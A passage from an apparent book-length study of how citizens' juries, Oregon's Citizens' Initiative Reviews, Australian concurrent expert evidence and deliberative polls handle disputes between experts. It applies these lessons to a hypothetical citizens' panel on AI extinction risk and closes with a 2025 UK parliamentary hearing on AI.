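With so many jurors, most would never get to speak in a single question session, so the organisers had experts rotate among small groups, according to *Hearing from Experts* (Carson 2017). Carson was research director of the newDemocracy Foundation, which organised the juries. Each room had seven circles of six jurors, with one empty chair in each circle. Six experts each took an empty chair, answered questions for 10 to 15 minutes and moved to the next circle. The group without an expert used the round to discuss what it had asked or wanted to ask. Jurors put unanswered questions on boards around the room, and the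 organisers got answers during the rest of the process.

By a rough calculation, 50 jurors who share a 45-minute session with a panel have less than a minute each, including the answers, while each juror in a circle of six has about two minutes with one expert. Carson reports that the searching questions often left the experts exhausted.

The circles have a serious disadvantage when the experts disagree. An expert in one circle doesn't hear what a rival says in the next, so neither can correct the other. The jurors have to notice the conflict and raise it with the experts. Panels allow fewer questions but let rivals respond immediately. An organiser could start with circles, collect the points on which the experts contradicted each other, and put those to a panel.

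In November, about two-thirds of the second jury concluded that South Australia should not take nuclear waste from other countries under any circumstances. Supporters of the plan complained that the choice of witnesses had favoured its opponents, while defenders of the process pointed out that the jurors had chosen the witnesses themselves.

Letting jurors choose witnesses makes it harder for a government to control what evidence they hear, and Roberts and Lightbody favour giving jurors some choice. But people who are new to a subject may not know whom they need to hear, and they may pick witnesses who support what they already think. If a jury selects witnesses by majority vote, the larger group of jurors could choose every witness, even without official interference.

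The two sides may also have meant different things by balance. It could mean equal numbers of witnesses for and against, or a group that reflects the distribution of expert opinion. Curious jurors might choose a list that fits neither meaning. An organiser who wants to let jurors choose could reserve a few places for each side's strongest witnesses and let the jurors fill the rest. The organiser should announce this rule before anyone knows how the jury will decide.

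### Debates, panels and training in other juries

Of the ten processes that Roberts and Lightbody reviewed, the Australian ones gave jurors the most say in choosing witnesses.

| Process | Citizens | Witnesses | Who chose the witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind farms, Scotland, 2013–14 | 47 in three juries | 5 per jury | Oversight panel |
| Fracking, Preston, 2016 | 15 | 5 | Oversight panel |
| Electricity, New Brunswick, 2015 | 12 | 7 | Organisers |
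| Energy, New South Wales, 2012 | 54 in each of two juries | 6 to 9 | Organisers on the first day, jurors on the second |
| Infrastructure, Victoria, 2016 | 43 in each of two juries | 17 and 8 | Oversight panel on the first day, then jurors |
| Nuclear industry, South Australia, first jury, 2016 | 50 | 23 | Jurors, from 85 names |
| Nuclear industry, South Australia, second jury, 2016 | 350 | 31 | Jurors, from 200 names |

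Witnesses were more likely to accept an invitation when the jurors had asked for them. Being chosen by the jury may be more flattering, but the longer Australian processes also differed in other ways. Some fed into government plans, while the Scottish and New Brunswick juries were research projects. The New Brunswick organisers approached 34 people to find seven witnesses.

Roberts and Lightbody found no single correct format and don't recommend formal debates over other arrangements, but they recommend plenty of time for questions. Several juries gave more time to questions than to talks. In Preston, 15-minute talks were followed by 25 minutes of questions, and a 1998 jury in the Southern Uplands of Scotland allowed 30 to 40 minutes of discussion after talks of 10 to 15 minutes.

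They also favour questioning witnesses as a panel, which fits the Brooklyn workshop, where Santer and Held could answer Christy immediately. In Scotland, most witnesses stayed only for their own session, so opponents usually missed what supporters had said in other sessions.

For contested subjects, Roberts and Lightbody also suggest inviting neutral witnesses, who can explain how the same evidence leads to different recommendations depending on what a person values. A "technical friend" can give more limited help by translating jargon and pointing out when two witnesses use a word differently. This person needs to know the field but doesn't have to give a view on the dispute.

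Training can prepare jurors for witnesses who contradict each other. Newer juries have used exercises that show jurors how to interpret evidence, place it in its political context and ask what makes it reliable. newDemocracy teaches six approaches to critical thinking, and its circles have six jurors to match. Oregon's citizen panels also start with practice in weighing competing arguments. Training costs less than finding more witnesses, and it doesn't tell jurors which side to believe. But Roberts and Lightbody describe these practices and don't measure whether trained jurors judge evidence more accurately.

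### What participants' questions can test

Jurors don't need scientific training to ask where a claim comes from. This question was useful in Scotland because few witnesses supplied links to further material, although the organisers had encouraged them to. Jurors can compare a written reply with the other side's, whereas a witness speaking in a hall can answer vaguely. When a witness uses a stock phrase such as "the science says" to end an argument, a juror can ask which study the witness has in mind, and a good facilitator can repeat the question if the witness avoids it.

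Participants can also find out who has an interest in the outcome. The three witnesses who spoke for wind farms in Scotland all worked for a renewable energy company or a trade body, and two of the seven witnesses themselves thought that an obvious interest made evidence less valuable. But the mock trials showed that knowing about such interests does little to help people judge a study. A company engineer may know better than anyone how often a turbine fails, so jurors still have to ask for the records.

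Questions are probably most effective at making witnesses explain themselves. Some of the Scottish talks had dense charts and technical terms, although the organisers had asked for simple slides. The Arizona juror who asked about the stand-in's height went further and found a doubtful assumption, but it was easy to spot because anyone can see that people differ in height.

Participants tend to miss what only specialists know. Even Koonin needed Santer and Held to tell him that the mismatch above the tropics was an old problem. Participants also cannot easily notice an assumption that all the witnesses share.

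In Scotland, jurors judged a witness's truthfulness partly by their ability to answer questions, especially when answers conflicted and nobody could be certain. An expert who admits uncertainty could therefore seem less reliable than a confident one. A facilitator can reduce this risk by asking every witness how sure they are and what would change their mind.

Jurors could put these ordinary questions to experts on AI extinction risk. They could ask a witness who gives a 25% chance of disaster whether that means everyone dies or includes futures in which people survive but lose control. They could also ask whether the figure comes from a model, a survey or personal judgment, and who pays the witness. The answers would show whether two experts with different numbers are estimating the same event.

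Jurors would still need an opposing expert to question what a laboratory test implies about more capable systems. A neutral witness could help, but neutrality is hard to define in this dispute. An expert who believes nobody can estimate the risk may seem neutral, yet some researchers on both sides would reject that belief. Organisers should therefore tell jurors that this belief is a position in the dispute, and let the other witnesses question it.

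## Campaign advocates before Oregon's citizen panels

Most of the Scottish witnesses doubted that such juries would influence political decisions. Advocates in Oregon have more reason to take part, because the state mails what the citizens write to every registered voter. In a Citizens' Initiative Review, about 20 voters chosen by lot spend four or five days on one ballot measure, a proposed law that the public will vote on at the next election. They hear from and question people on both sides, then write a page of findings and arguments, which Oregon prints in its official voter pamphlet.

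The review adapts Crosby's citizens' jury. Oregon's legislature created the review in 2009 and made it permanent in 2011, after two panels had met. A state commission picks the measures, and a non-profit, Healthy Democracy, ran all nine panels that met between 2010 and 2014, including three pilots outside the statewide programme. Many of the advocates come from campaigns trying to win an election, so the reviews are a hard test of whether citizens can get reliable facts from people who are trying to persuade them.

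### From a campaign's claim to a printed finding

*Empowering Voters through Better Information* (Gastil, Knobloch and Richards, 2015) describes the four-day version of the citizen panel that Healthy Democracy used in 2014. On the first day, panellists learned about the process and the measure, and received a list of claims mostly written by the advocates. They looked for conflicts between the two sides' claims, and on the second morning they turned these into questions.

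The advocates answered the panellists' questions in three sessions on the second and third days. The first session covered why the measure was on the ballot, the second what it contained and the third what effects it might have. Advocates for both sides sat together, so each could rebut the other immediately, and the panellists could ask further questions. In 2010 and 2012 the two sides had no such exchange. Gastil and colleagues think the change helped panellists weigh the competing arguments. But the panellists had written their questions before hearing anyone, so advocates sometimes answered a question early and had to answer it again in a later session.

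The panellists sorted the claims by strength and reliability, edited them and voted until they had about ten. These became the Key Findings, which needed a supermajority's support. On the last day, the panellists also wrote the arguments for and against the measure. In 2010 and 2012, panellists wrote for the side they favoured. In 2014, Healthy Democracy assigned them to a side at random, and the researchers who watched thought the panellists paid more attention to what voters needed to know and less to beating the other group.

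Panellists often ranked the claims before they could edit them. Some claims dropped out because of a statistical error or biased wording, even though they contained important information. If Lind had told the residents that the lake treatment always kills trout in soft water, they might have rejected the claim because of the word "always" and lost the point about soft water. In Mazur's exchange over power lines, by contrast, scientists could rewrite their claims when others objected to them.

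### Genetically engineered crops in Jackson County

The first review of 2014 concerned a measure to ban genetically engineered crops in Jackson County, in south-western Oregon. Twenty of the county's voters met in Medford from 27 to 30 April, three weeks before the election. Roberts and Lightbody record that the panel heard three advocates for the ban and two against. According to ENEWSPF's *Center for Food Safety Testifies Before Panel* (2014), one witness was George Kimbrell of the Center for Food Safety, which campaigns against such crops.

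Jefferson Public Radio's *Ag Industry Rallies to Defeat Oregon Anti-GMO Measure* (2014) reported that neither campaign seemed eager to argue about whether genetically engineered crops harm people or the environment. Supporters said the ban would save family farms. They worried mainly that pollen from engineered sugar beet would drift into other farmers' fields and make those farmers' seed unsaleable.

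The panel's page in the Citizens' Initiative Review's (2021) collection of statements has ten findings and five arguments for each side, and it shows what happened to three of the disputes.

| Dispute | Argument for the ban | Argument against the ban | Finding backed by a supermajority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can farmers keep the pollen out of other fields? | Contamination is nearly unavoidable | Distance, isolation and timed pollen release can prevent or reduce it | There is no practical way to stop it |
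| What would enforcement cost? | Three counties with similar laws had spent nothing | The county might have to hire and train staff | Counties with similar laws had no violations and no enforcement costs |
| Are the crops safe? | Most tolerate heavy use of herbicides, which end up in food and water | Most mainstream science reports that they are safe and beneficial | Most mainstream science supports their safety and value, but not blanket acceptance or rejection |

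The findings suggest that the panellists looked into patent law, the record of other counties, and who would have to pay for testing a field. They sided with the supporters on pollen and enforcement, and largely with the opponents on safety.

The enforcement finding is weaker than it looks because the panel's page has no estimate for Jackson County itself. The county's administrator had estimated that the ban could cost $219,000 a year to enforce, though he said he couldn't vouch for the figure, according to Ballotpedia's *Jackson County Genetically Modified Organism Ban, Measure 15-119 (May 2014)*. Other counties' experience is relevant, but readers would have been better informed if the page had also included his estimate.

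The panel had found a possible crux in the question of pollen, because the supporters would lose much of their case if distance and timing could keep the crops apart. Field measurements could help answer that question, but the page has none. Nor is there a count of the specialists who thought the crops could coexist, only a statement that most of the panellists believed one side.

The opponents' first argument also stayed on the page although a finding contradicted it. They claimed that any citizen or interest group could bring a "costly, frivolous lawsuit" against a grower on suspicion alone. According to the findings, the person suing would have to prove contamination and pay for any tests. Gastil and colleagues also count the argument as an error, because the measure didn't authorise baseless lawsuits and Oregon law requires anyone who loses such a suit to pay the other side's legal fees.

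### Majority science and a majority for the ban

The finding on safety was a fair account of the scientific consensus on food. The American Association for the Advancement of Science had said in 2012 that eating food from genetically modified crops was no riskier than eating the same food from conventionally bred ones. The panel heard from three advocates for the ban and two against it, but didn't report that scientists were evenly split. However, the finding came last of the ten and gave no figure for how many scientists agreed. The opponents' version of the same claim left out the qualification about blanket acceptance. This may be an editing error, since Gastil and colleagues report that changes to the findings didn't always reach the arguments.

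The panellists voted 14 to 6 for the ban, although Healthy Democracy omitted the vote from the panel's page. In May, 66% of the county's voters also supported it. Steven Dubois of the Associated Press quoted the president of the Oregon Farm Bureau as saying that ideology had defeated "sound science and common sense". The panel's page suggests another explanation. Someone can accept that the food is safe and still want to protect farmers who sell seed, and the consensus on food safety doesn't resolve the question about pollen.

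Two more panels met that year, in Oregon and Colorado, to consider whether shops should have to label genetically engineered food. Some of the same advocates appeared and gave similar testimony. The Oregon page doesn't include what most scientists thought about safety. It mentions the health dispute only in the arguments for labelling, which cite a consumer organisation and a medical body that still had questions about long-term effects. Whether voters read about the balance of expert opinion evidently depended on which claims their panel kept. An organiser who considers this information essential should reserve a place for it on the page.

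The Oregon panel opposed labelling by 11 votes to 9, and the Colorado panel supported it by 11 to 9. Either result would have flipped if two people in the majority had changed their minds. Votes this close are weak evidence of what informed citizens in general would think, so the panels' written reasons deserve more attention than the count.

### How well the panels deliberated

Two or three researchers sat in on each 2014 review and coded the quality of every part of the agenda. All the panellists filled in questionnaires, 99 people in 2014 and 48 in each of the two earlier years. Gastil and colleagues graded the nine reviews from 2010 to 2014, most often giving an A- for both rigour and democratic process and a B+ for the final page. The Jackson County review got a B+ for all three. Its facilitators had hurried the small groups through votes ranking the advocates' claims, which left less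 time to discuss them.

In 2014, 71% of panellists said they had definitely learned enough to make a good decision, down from 90% in 2010. The 2014 measures were more technical, the reviews were a day shorter, and Healthy Democracy had dropped the neutral background witnesses who used to verify or debunk the advocates' claims. The researchers can't separate the effects of these changes, but they suspect that some panellists found it hard to resolve conflicts between the advocates without a neutral witness.

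In all three years, nearly all the panellists were satisfied or very satisfied that the staff had been impartial, and none were dissatisfied. The information officers in Scotland sometimes played devil's advocate when a group agreed too easily. Oregon's facilitators don't, which protects their neutrality but leaves the advocates and the panellists themselves to raise every objection.

The panellists were less happy with the advocates, who often misjudged their audience. Some talked to them as if they were ordinary voters watching a commercial, and others used jargon. Panellists became frustrated when advocates avoided questions or gave no concrete answer.

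Gastil and colleagues then checked the nine pages sentence by sentence against the text of each measure, the evidence the panellists had received and other public information. On average, 98% of the sentences were free of error. Five pages had no errors, and the lowest score was 91.3%, for the Oregon page on food labels. In one typical mistake, a page on casinos said that 25 cents of every dollar of casino revenue would go to the state lottery, but the lottery would receive only 80% of that, or 20 cents.

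A page can score highly and still be incomplete. The Jackson County panellists had discussed grounds on which a court might strike down the ban, but their page left these out. Farmers who grew engineered alfalfa sued the county on the same grounds that November. The score also can't measure accuracy when nobody knows the answer. A panel in Phoenix, Arizona, printed one review's estimate that a pension reform would cost taxpayers $350 million, followed by an estimate from actuaries that it would save up to $500 million. Both sentences could accurately report what somebody calculated, but a voter still wouldn't know which estimate to believe. A page that listed conflicting estimates of AI extinction risk would leave readers in the same position unless it explained why the estimates differ.

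The evaluators had some ties to the programme. They wrote their report for the Democracy Fund, a foundation that had also helped pay for the 2014 expansion, and asked Healthy Democracy for comments on it. But they still published the errors and lower grades, and noted in several places that Healthy Democracy disagreed.

### What voters learned from the page

Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge*, combined survey experiments on 13 reviews held in five American states from 2010 to 2018. The surveys covered 10,872 registered voters in the month before each election. The researchers randomly varied what voters read, then asked them whether claims about the measure were true or false and how confident they were in their answers. They scored answers on the 82 claims from -2 for a confident mistake to +2 for a confident correct answer.

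Voters who hadn't read the panel's page chose the correct answer 44% of the time. The paper gives a figure of about 60% for readers, but it also gives the gain as about 10 percentage points, which would make it 54%. The effect on the accuracy score was small on average, at 0.18 standard deviations, and was positive in 12 of the 13 reviews. Democrats and Republicans improved by similar amounts, so the gain didn't come only from people whose party already agreed with the page.

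Results for individual claims were less consistent. The researchers had enough answers to test 69 claims. With a correction for the number of tests, the page improved answers on 21 claims and had no statistically significant effect on the other 48. Without the correction, it made answers significantly worse on three.

Readers of the panel's page also chose the correct answer more often than readers of the state's official guide to the same measure (50% of the time, compared with 44%). In another set of surveys, 60% of answers were correct when voters had read both documents, and 49% when they had read only the official guide. The official guide was fairly easy to improve on, because officials have to stay neutral and so often write their guides in technical language.

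These experiments support using a citizen panel to pass on what it learned to people who never heard the witnesses. They measured knowledge only once, so they don't show how much voters remembered when they filled in their ballots. The paper also doesn't report whether readers accurately understood how experts were divided, so the effect on false balance remains unknown.

Reading the page may also change opinions. The *Evaluation of the 2010 Citizens' Initiative Review* found that readers became much less inclined to support either of that year's measures. The panel had opposed the measure for longer prison sentences by 21 votes to 3 but supported the one that would have set up medical marijuana dispensaries by 13 to 11, so readers weren't simply copying its vote. The same evaluation reported that readers had learned more about both measures, whereas the later pooled analysis found no gain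 in knowledge on sentencing.

The sentencing measure still passed with 57% of the vote. In 2014, 54% of likely Oregon voters had heard of the reviews, but only 36% read a review page before they finished their ballots.

### The reviews since 2014

Organisers have since tried the format in Massachusetts, California, Switzerland and Finland. The Scholars Strategy Network (2017) describes a Massachusetts bill that would fund reviews from the state budget. Oregon's reviews depend on private donations.

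The programme still has a legal basis in Oregon. The Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 250 — Initiative and Referendum* provides for the commission, regulates contributions to it and requires someone to determine whether it has enough money to hold panels. The Oregon Secretary of State (2026) also gives the commission a section in the August edition of its voters' pamphlet manual. But a panel needs a measure to review, and *Nearly every proposed Oregon initiative won't make it onto the November ballot* (Maldonado, 2026) reported that by late June only one citizen petition was on track for the November 2026 ballot. That petition failed to qualify, and according to News From The States (2026), Oregonians will vote on no initiatives this year for the first time since 1966.

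### When the campaigns control the evidence

The main objection to the format is that people with an interest in the result decide much of what the panellists hear. In some reviews the advocates also chose additional witnesses. From 2014 they supplied most of the opening claims, partly because earlier panels had wasted hours editing sentences as a group. Gastil and colleagues warn that this gave the advocates more power, since their wording could appear on the printed page, and that panellists had too little time to add their own findings. The share of panellists who were very satisfied with the Key Findings fell from 65% in 2010 to 38% in 2014, though the shorter timetable probably contributed.

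If both campaigns avoid a subject, such as a law's weakest legal clause, it may never reach the list. This is one reason to restore the neutral witnesses. Healthy Democracy did so for single sessions in a few of the 2014 reviews. But neutral witnesses are expensive to find, and advocates sometimes dispute their neutrality, as they did in Scotland.

Healthy Democracy found other remedies later in the year. The Colorado and Phoenix panels had more time to revise the claims. In Phoenix, a university institute drafted the opening list with both campaigns, so neither side alone controlled the wording. The Phoenix panelists were among the most satisfied that year.

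A campaign can also stay away. One that expects to win, or can reach voters through advertising, has little to gain from four days of questions and a page it can't control. In Jackson County, the ban's supporters spoke for their official campaign, but Healthy Democracy had to look for opponents itself. By the time the panel wrote its page, the opposing campaign had received more than $450,000 from chemical companies, so it wasn't short of money.

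A substitute advocate lets the panel hear both sides, but may not make the case the absent campaign would have made. The organisers could ask the campaign for its claims in writing and tell voters that it declined to attend. They could also brief substitutes earlier, because Gastil and colleagues found that advocates who came unprepared struggled to answer the panel's questions.

AI extinction risk has no official campaigns, so an organiser would have to decide who submits the first claims. Three groups of researchers could each submit ten: those who expect catastrophe, those who dismiss it, and those who think the risk can't be estimated. The panellists could then look for contradictions, as Oregon's panellists did, and each witness could rewrite a rejected claim once before the panel dropped it.

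## Rival experts answering the same questions together

In Oregon, the campaigns submitted their claims and the panellists had to look for conflicts between them. Many Australian courts have the experts identify the conflicts instead. The rival experts meet before the trial, write down what they agree and disagree about, and then answer the judge's questions side by side. This is formally called concurrent expert evidence, though lawyers often call it hot-tubbing.

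*Merton and the Hot Tub* (Edmond, 2009) traces the method to experiments in the 1970s. Australian judges adopted it more widely around 2000 because they worried about partisan witnesses, long trials and high costs. By then, most of the country had effectively abolished civil juries, so a single judge usually questions the experts and decides the case. Nearly everything known about the method therefore comes from its use with people who weigh testimony professionally, and citizens would probably need more help doing so.

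Other countries have copied this method. England added it to its court rules in April 2013, after a pilot in Manchester. Rares, an Australian federal judge, mentions interest in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom in *Using the "Hot Tub"* (2017).

### The private meeting and the joint hearing

Each expert first writes a separate report. Experts from the same or related fields then meet, preferably face to face and usually without lawyers. Under the New South Wales court rules, they must use their own professional judgment and ignore any instruction to avoid agreement. They write a joint report listing the points they agree on, the points they dispute and their reasons for disagreeing. Normally, only the disputed points go to trial.

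In the English version, the parties turn the disputed points into a numbered agenda and give it to the judge in advance (Genn 2012, *Manchester Concurrent Evidence Pilot*). At the trial, the experts, usually two to four, take the oath together and sit at one table. The judge works through the agenda, hearing every expert's answer on one issue before moving to the next.

The experts can speak at length, comment on each other's answers and question each other. At the end, the judge asks whether anyone wants to add or correct anything. In most of the Australian sessions that Edmond watched, the lawyers then cross-examined the experts much as they would in an ordinary trial, but they could also put the same question to several experts or ask one to comment on what another had just said.

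Experts can also take turns without a discussion. Some English judges hear all the experts on one issue, one after another, before moving to the next. In 2017 the English rules reserved the term "concurrent expert evidence" for the joint discussion, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New provisions for concurrent expert evidence or hot tubbing* (2017).

### How a joint report narrows a dispute

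Suppose Ortiz and Lind meet before the residents hear them. Ortiz has written that the lake treatment is safe, and Lind that it will kill the trout. They spend an afternoon reviewing the same water records, then sign this list.

| Point | Ortiz | Lind |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium kills trout if the water turns acidic | Agrees | Agrees |
| In August, the lake has enough natural lime to prevent this | Agrees | Agrees |
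| In April, the lake has enough natural lime to prevent this | Yes, judging by the yearly average | No, because melting snow dilutes the lime |

The two scientists at first disagreed about the whole treatment, but now they disagree about only one month. The town could test the water next April, or treat the lake in August, when neither scientist expects harm. The residents can then use their question time on the remaining issues, such as whether August is too late to stop this year's algae.

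Mazur had a similar purpose when he refereed an exchange of claims over power lines, but he carried the lists between scientists who didn't meet. A meeting is quicker, because Lind can ask at once which records Ortiz used, but no referee watches the experts decide what to leave out.

The zoos in Melbourne and Sydney wanted to import eight Asian elephants. Sixteen experts gave evidence to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed Australian government decisions. All had doctorates in fields related to animal behaviour, but some had worked in zoos and others in the wild. Garry Downes, the tribunal's president, described the case in a talk published by the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (2006).

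One witness was head of wildlife at the RSPCA, an animal welfare charity, and another was the director of an association of British and Irish zoos. They were in different parts of the United Kingdom, so they could only meet by telephone, and they had no lawyers to guide them, but they wrote several pages on where they agreed and disagreed. Both wanted better conditions for captive elephants, and they agreed on the uses and limits of two earlier reports about elephants. They disagreed about the benefits of importing and breeding elephants, and about whether to breed them at a younger age than in the wild.

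The joint report didn't settle the main question about the imports, which the tribunal still had to decide. But it meant that neither witness needed to spend time showing that they cared about elephants or attacking another report that both thought was limited.

The reasons for disagreement in a joint report are as useful as the list. Downes notes that experts can disagree because their field has an open controversy, because they belong to different schools of thought, or because they learned their subject in different settings, as the elephant experts had. They can also assume different facts, or reach different conclusions from the same facts. If Ortiz and Lind assume different facts about the water, someone can check those facts. If one of them has only studied warm lakes, the residents can ask how well that experience applies to their lake.

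Two experts on AI extinction risk could ask each other to swap assumptions and estimate the risk again. Suppose one expects human-level AI within five years and puts the risk at 30%, while the other expects it to take fifty years and puts the risk at 2%. If the second expert would say 25% if human-level AI were five years away, they disagree mainly about timing. If the second expert would still say 2%, timing explains little of their disagreement.

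Some Australian reformers would have preferred a single neutral expert. Hal Sperling, a retired judge, recalled a trial about whether a surgeon had left a radioactive substance in a patient's lungs. Two experts looked at the same X-ray. One said the substance was obviously there, and the other saw nothing abnormal. Sperling asked what a judge could do with such evidence. Downes replied that a single expert might have been either of those two, so the choice of expert would have decided the case. The same problem would arise if an organiser looked for one neutral expert to tell a citizens' jury how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

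### What judges and experts reported

The largest claims for the method are that it saves time. Peter McClellan, a senior judge in New South Wales and one of its main promoters, said that expert evidence could take half the usual time, or as little as 20% of it. Judges have reported similar savings in individual cases.

| Case | Estimated time by the usual method | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary of the Coonawarra wine region, Australia, whole hearing | Six months | Five weeks |
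| Traffic dispute, Western Australia, expert evidence | A week or more | Less than a day |
| Care of a disabled child, England, expert evidence | Two days | Four hours |

The English figure comes from a 2011 judgment quoted in the Civil Justice Council's *Concurrent Expert Evidence and 'Hot-Tubbing' in English Litigation since the 'Jackson Reforms'* (2016). The judge asked three experts the same questions under each topic, and noted how little they tried to score points. Savings this large are hard to dismiss, but no court heard the same case with experts testifying both together and separately, and judges are more likely to write about sessions that went well.

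The Administrative Appeals Tribunal carried out the main Australian study, in nearly 50 cases it had selected. It kept statistics and collected the opinions of tribunal members, lawyers and experts. In a talk, Downes reported that concurrent evidence was generally effective and "broadly liked, even by lawyers", but he chose not to give the figures.

The Manchester pilot began in June 2010. By the time of Genn's interim report, only three trials had used the method, in disputes over faulty vehicles, damaged cargo and a boundary. The parties in about 15 other cases had agreed to use it, but most of these cases settled before trial. Genn's findings are based on 16 questionnaires from the judges, lawyers and experts in the three trials.

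All three judges liked the method. In the boundary case the two sides disagreed by about 10 centimetres, and a solicitor on the losing side said it helped to hear both surveyors together on each point. The judge thought the method had halved the court time. One expert, who had given evidence for 43 years, was glad to answer the other expert directly instead of explaining the point to a barrister first.

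The barristers mostly thought the method tested the evidence less rigorously than cross-examination, while the judges, solicitors and experts were divided. Losing some of their own role may have influenced the barristers' view, but they also know best what a good cross-examination can uncover. Most of the lawyers saw little or no saving in cost, partly because experts charge by the day, even when they finish early.

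Genn recommended that English courts adopt the method as an option, although she had called the evidence slim. The New Law Journal found this curious, but an optional procedure needs less support than a compulsory one because a judge can decline to use it.

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the English civil courts, later surveyed judges, lawyers and expert witnesses. All the judges said the method helped the court, and 94% of practitioners agreed, according to the lawyers Fosler and Swan. They add that people generally thought it improved the quality of the evidence. Elliott writes in *Hot-tubbing* that there is little evidence of the cost savings the reform was meant to bring.

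These figures measure satisfaction and court time, not whether the judges decided correctly. Genn's questionnaires collected people's opinions of the process. The judge in the cargo case said the session let him make sure he understood what the experts' laboratory methods could and couldn't show. That is a good sign, but people can feel they understand a dispute and still believe the wrong expert.

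A better test would use a dispute with a known answer. One group of listeners would hear the experts one after the other, and another would hear them together. Salerno and colleagues' mock-jury experiment, in which one expert's study was clearly better, would be easy to adapt.

### Dominant experts and false agreement

Joint sessions may favor the most forceful expert. Edmond asks how judges should handle experts who differ in experience and confidence. McClellan says the tension soon drops, and people who might otherwise be shy "are able to relax and contribute fully". But this is the impression of someone who promotes the format, and a judge has more power than a facilitator to interrupt a talkative professor. A facilitator could ask every expert for a short written answer before anyone speaks, and change who speaks first for each question.

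Experts may also agree too easily. Edmond points out that they have reasons to settle in private. An agreement can end the case and spare them cross-examination, and they still get paid for their work before the trial. Three neurosurgeons who meet without lawyers may share an interest in limiting surgeons' liability. Once the experts sign an agreement, the lawyers will struggle to reopen the point.

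Edmond adds that agreement does not make the evidence accurate. Two town planners can reasonably compromise on the size of a building, but two forensic scientists can't compromise by calling fingerprints a half-match. If one expert put extinction risk at 1% and another put it at 50%, they could agree to write "about 10%", and the citizens wouldn't learn what either expert thinks.

Supporters can reply that a joint report has to list the disputes as well as the agreements, and that the experts still face questions in public. Edmond accepts that the method should improve communication and understanding if it leaves room for vigorous cross-examination. In a mini-public, the organisers could ask each expert to note any claim they dropped or softened during the meeting, and why, so that jurors could see whether Lind had changed her mind or only given in.

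Sometimes the experts do not agree at all. In an Australian case involving Perpetual Trustees, Justice Harrison found that the joint session mainly showed how unlikely the experts were to agree on the important issues, and he said that it had "degenerated". Citizens could still learn from a failed session if they could tell a scientific disagreement from a personal one. The Manchester judges did not recommend the method for cases in which an expert's credibility or independence was in doubt. A session on AI would have the same problem if the experts spent it accusing each other of working for the industry or selling books.

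Edmond also doubts that sitting together makes experts less biased. In an ordinary trial, opposing experts often sit in the courtroom and hear each other's testimony, so the method only seats them closer together. Lawyers choose experts who already hold a view that helps their case, and those experts can be sincere. If private meetings put a client's case at risk, lawyers may pick experts who never concede anything.

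This is less of a problem for a mini-public. The organisers usually choose the witnesses, so they can look for people who have changed their minds in public. Citizens also want to hear sincere views, since they are trying to find out why informed people disagree.

A joint session does little by itself to prevent false balance, because Ortiz and Lind look like equals whether they share a table or stand at two lecterns. But the joint report is a convenient place for organisers to show how expert opinion is divided. Both scientists could sign a statement that about 90 of 100 lake scientists expect the fish to survive. Edmond notes that experts sometimes disagree about how much consensus their field has. In that case, each could name the survey they rely on, and the residents could compare the surveys' questions.

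### Expert panels in deliberative polls

In a deliberative poll, the organisers choose the topic and the proposals, but the participants work in small groups to write the questions for the experts. A panel of experts then answers the questions in a plenary session with all the groups. Unlike experts in an Australian court, the panel doesn't normally start from a joint report.

A poll of American high-school teachers on how schools should use and regulate AI alternated between small groups and sessions with the experts. The schedule published by Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that houses Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab, allotted 75 minutes to small groups and then 45 minutes to the experts, with both repeated after a break.

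If ten groups each ask one question in a 45-minute plenary, the panel has four and a half minutes per question. Three experts would get 90 seconds each, with no time to reply to one another. Organisers could merge similar questions. They could also send the questions to the experts beforehand, so that the panel could report any agreement in one sentence and spend the rest of the time on what they dispute.

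The largest of the centre's polls on AI had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They met by video in 166 small groups, on a platform that used AI to moderate the discussion. The poll questions were about chatbots, including whether a chatbot should remember past conversations and whether people should be allowed to use one for a romantic relationship. Participants weighed arguments for and against each proposal, and Fishkin says that "panels of competing experts" answered the participants' questions.

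The centre's announcement of the results doesn't name the experts or describe what they disagreed about, so readers can't tell whether any panellists thought advanced AI might be catastrophic, or how many worked in the industry. This matters because Meta, which makes chatbots, was a partner in the poll, and participants had a more positive view of AI afterwards.

In a second poll, participants considered whether governments should use AI to help decide where refugees live, who joins a welfare-to-work programme and which prisoners get parole. They too became more supportive overall after learning about these uses.

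Both polls had control groups, so the researchers could separate the effect of deliberation from other changes in opinion. But participants also discussed the issue and received information, so the comparison doesn't show how much the expert panel added. The 1994 British poll on crime has the same limitation. The panels might account for most of what people learned, or they might mainly have answered questions that a good briefing paper could have covered.

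Organisers could find out at fairly low cost by surveying participants just before and just after the plenary session, with questions of fact as well as opinion. If they also asked both times how evenly experts are divided, they could see whether the panel had created false balance.

### Two professors before a parliamentary committee

On 17 December 2025, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned two American professors together about AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks people should never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Ethan Mollick, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton business school, studies how AI affects work and education. The uncorrected transcript of *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) records their answers to several shared questions.

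| Question | Yampolskiy | Mollick |
|---|---|---|
| Can big technology companies regulate themselves? | No, because they can't control what they are building | No, because they want profit and can't foresee every effect |
| What will happen in the next ten years, and how certain are you? | Human-level AI between 2027 and 2030, with a probability of about 90%, and superintelligence soon after | Probably AI that is strong at some tasks and weak at others; no precise probability for superintelligence |
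| How concerned are you about superintelligent AI, from 1 to 10? | 11 | 4 or 5 |

Both professors said no to self-regulation, and a joint report could have listed this as a point of agreement. But their reasons lead to different policies. An outside regulator might be enough if the problem is profit and lack of foresight, as Mollick said, but a regulator can't ask a company for a safe version if nobody knows how to control the technology, as Yampolskiy said. Yampolskiy claimed that no company had published even a rigorous blog post on how it would control superintelligence. The committee did not ask Mollick whether he accepted that.

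When asked about the next ten years, the two experts partly addressed different subjects. Yampolskiy talked mostly about what AI would be able to do, and Mollick about how employers and schools would adopt it. Mollick twice told the committee that his remarks did not contradict the worry about extinction. Both could be right about that period, since workplaces could be changing slowly in 2029 while a laboratory builds far more powerful AI.

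They did disagree about how far to trust forecasts, though neither remarked on it. Yampolskiy took his dates from prediction markets, which he called the best tool for predicting the future. Mollick cited forecasts that had failed. He said that in 2022 the best forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and insiders gave it 8%. Two companies' systems won gold in 2025. Mollick concluded that governments should plan for several scenarios.

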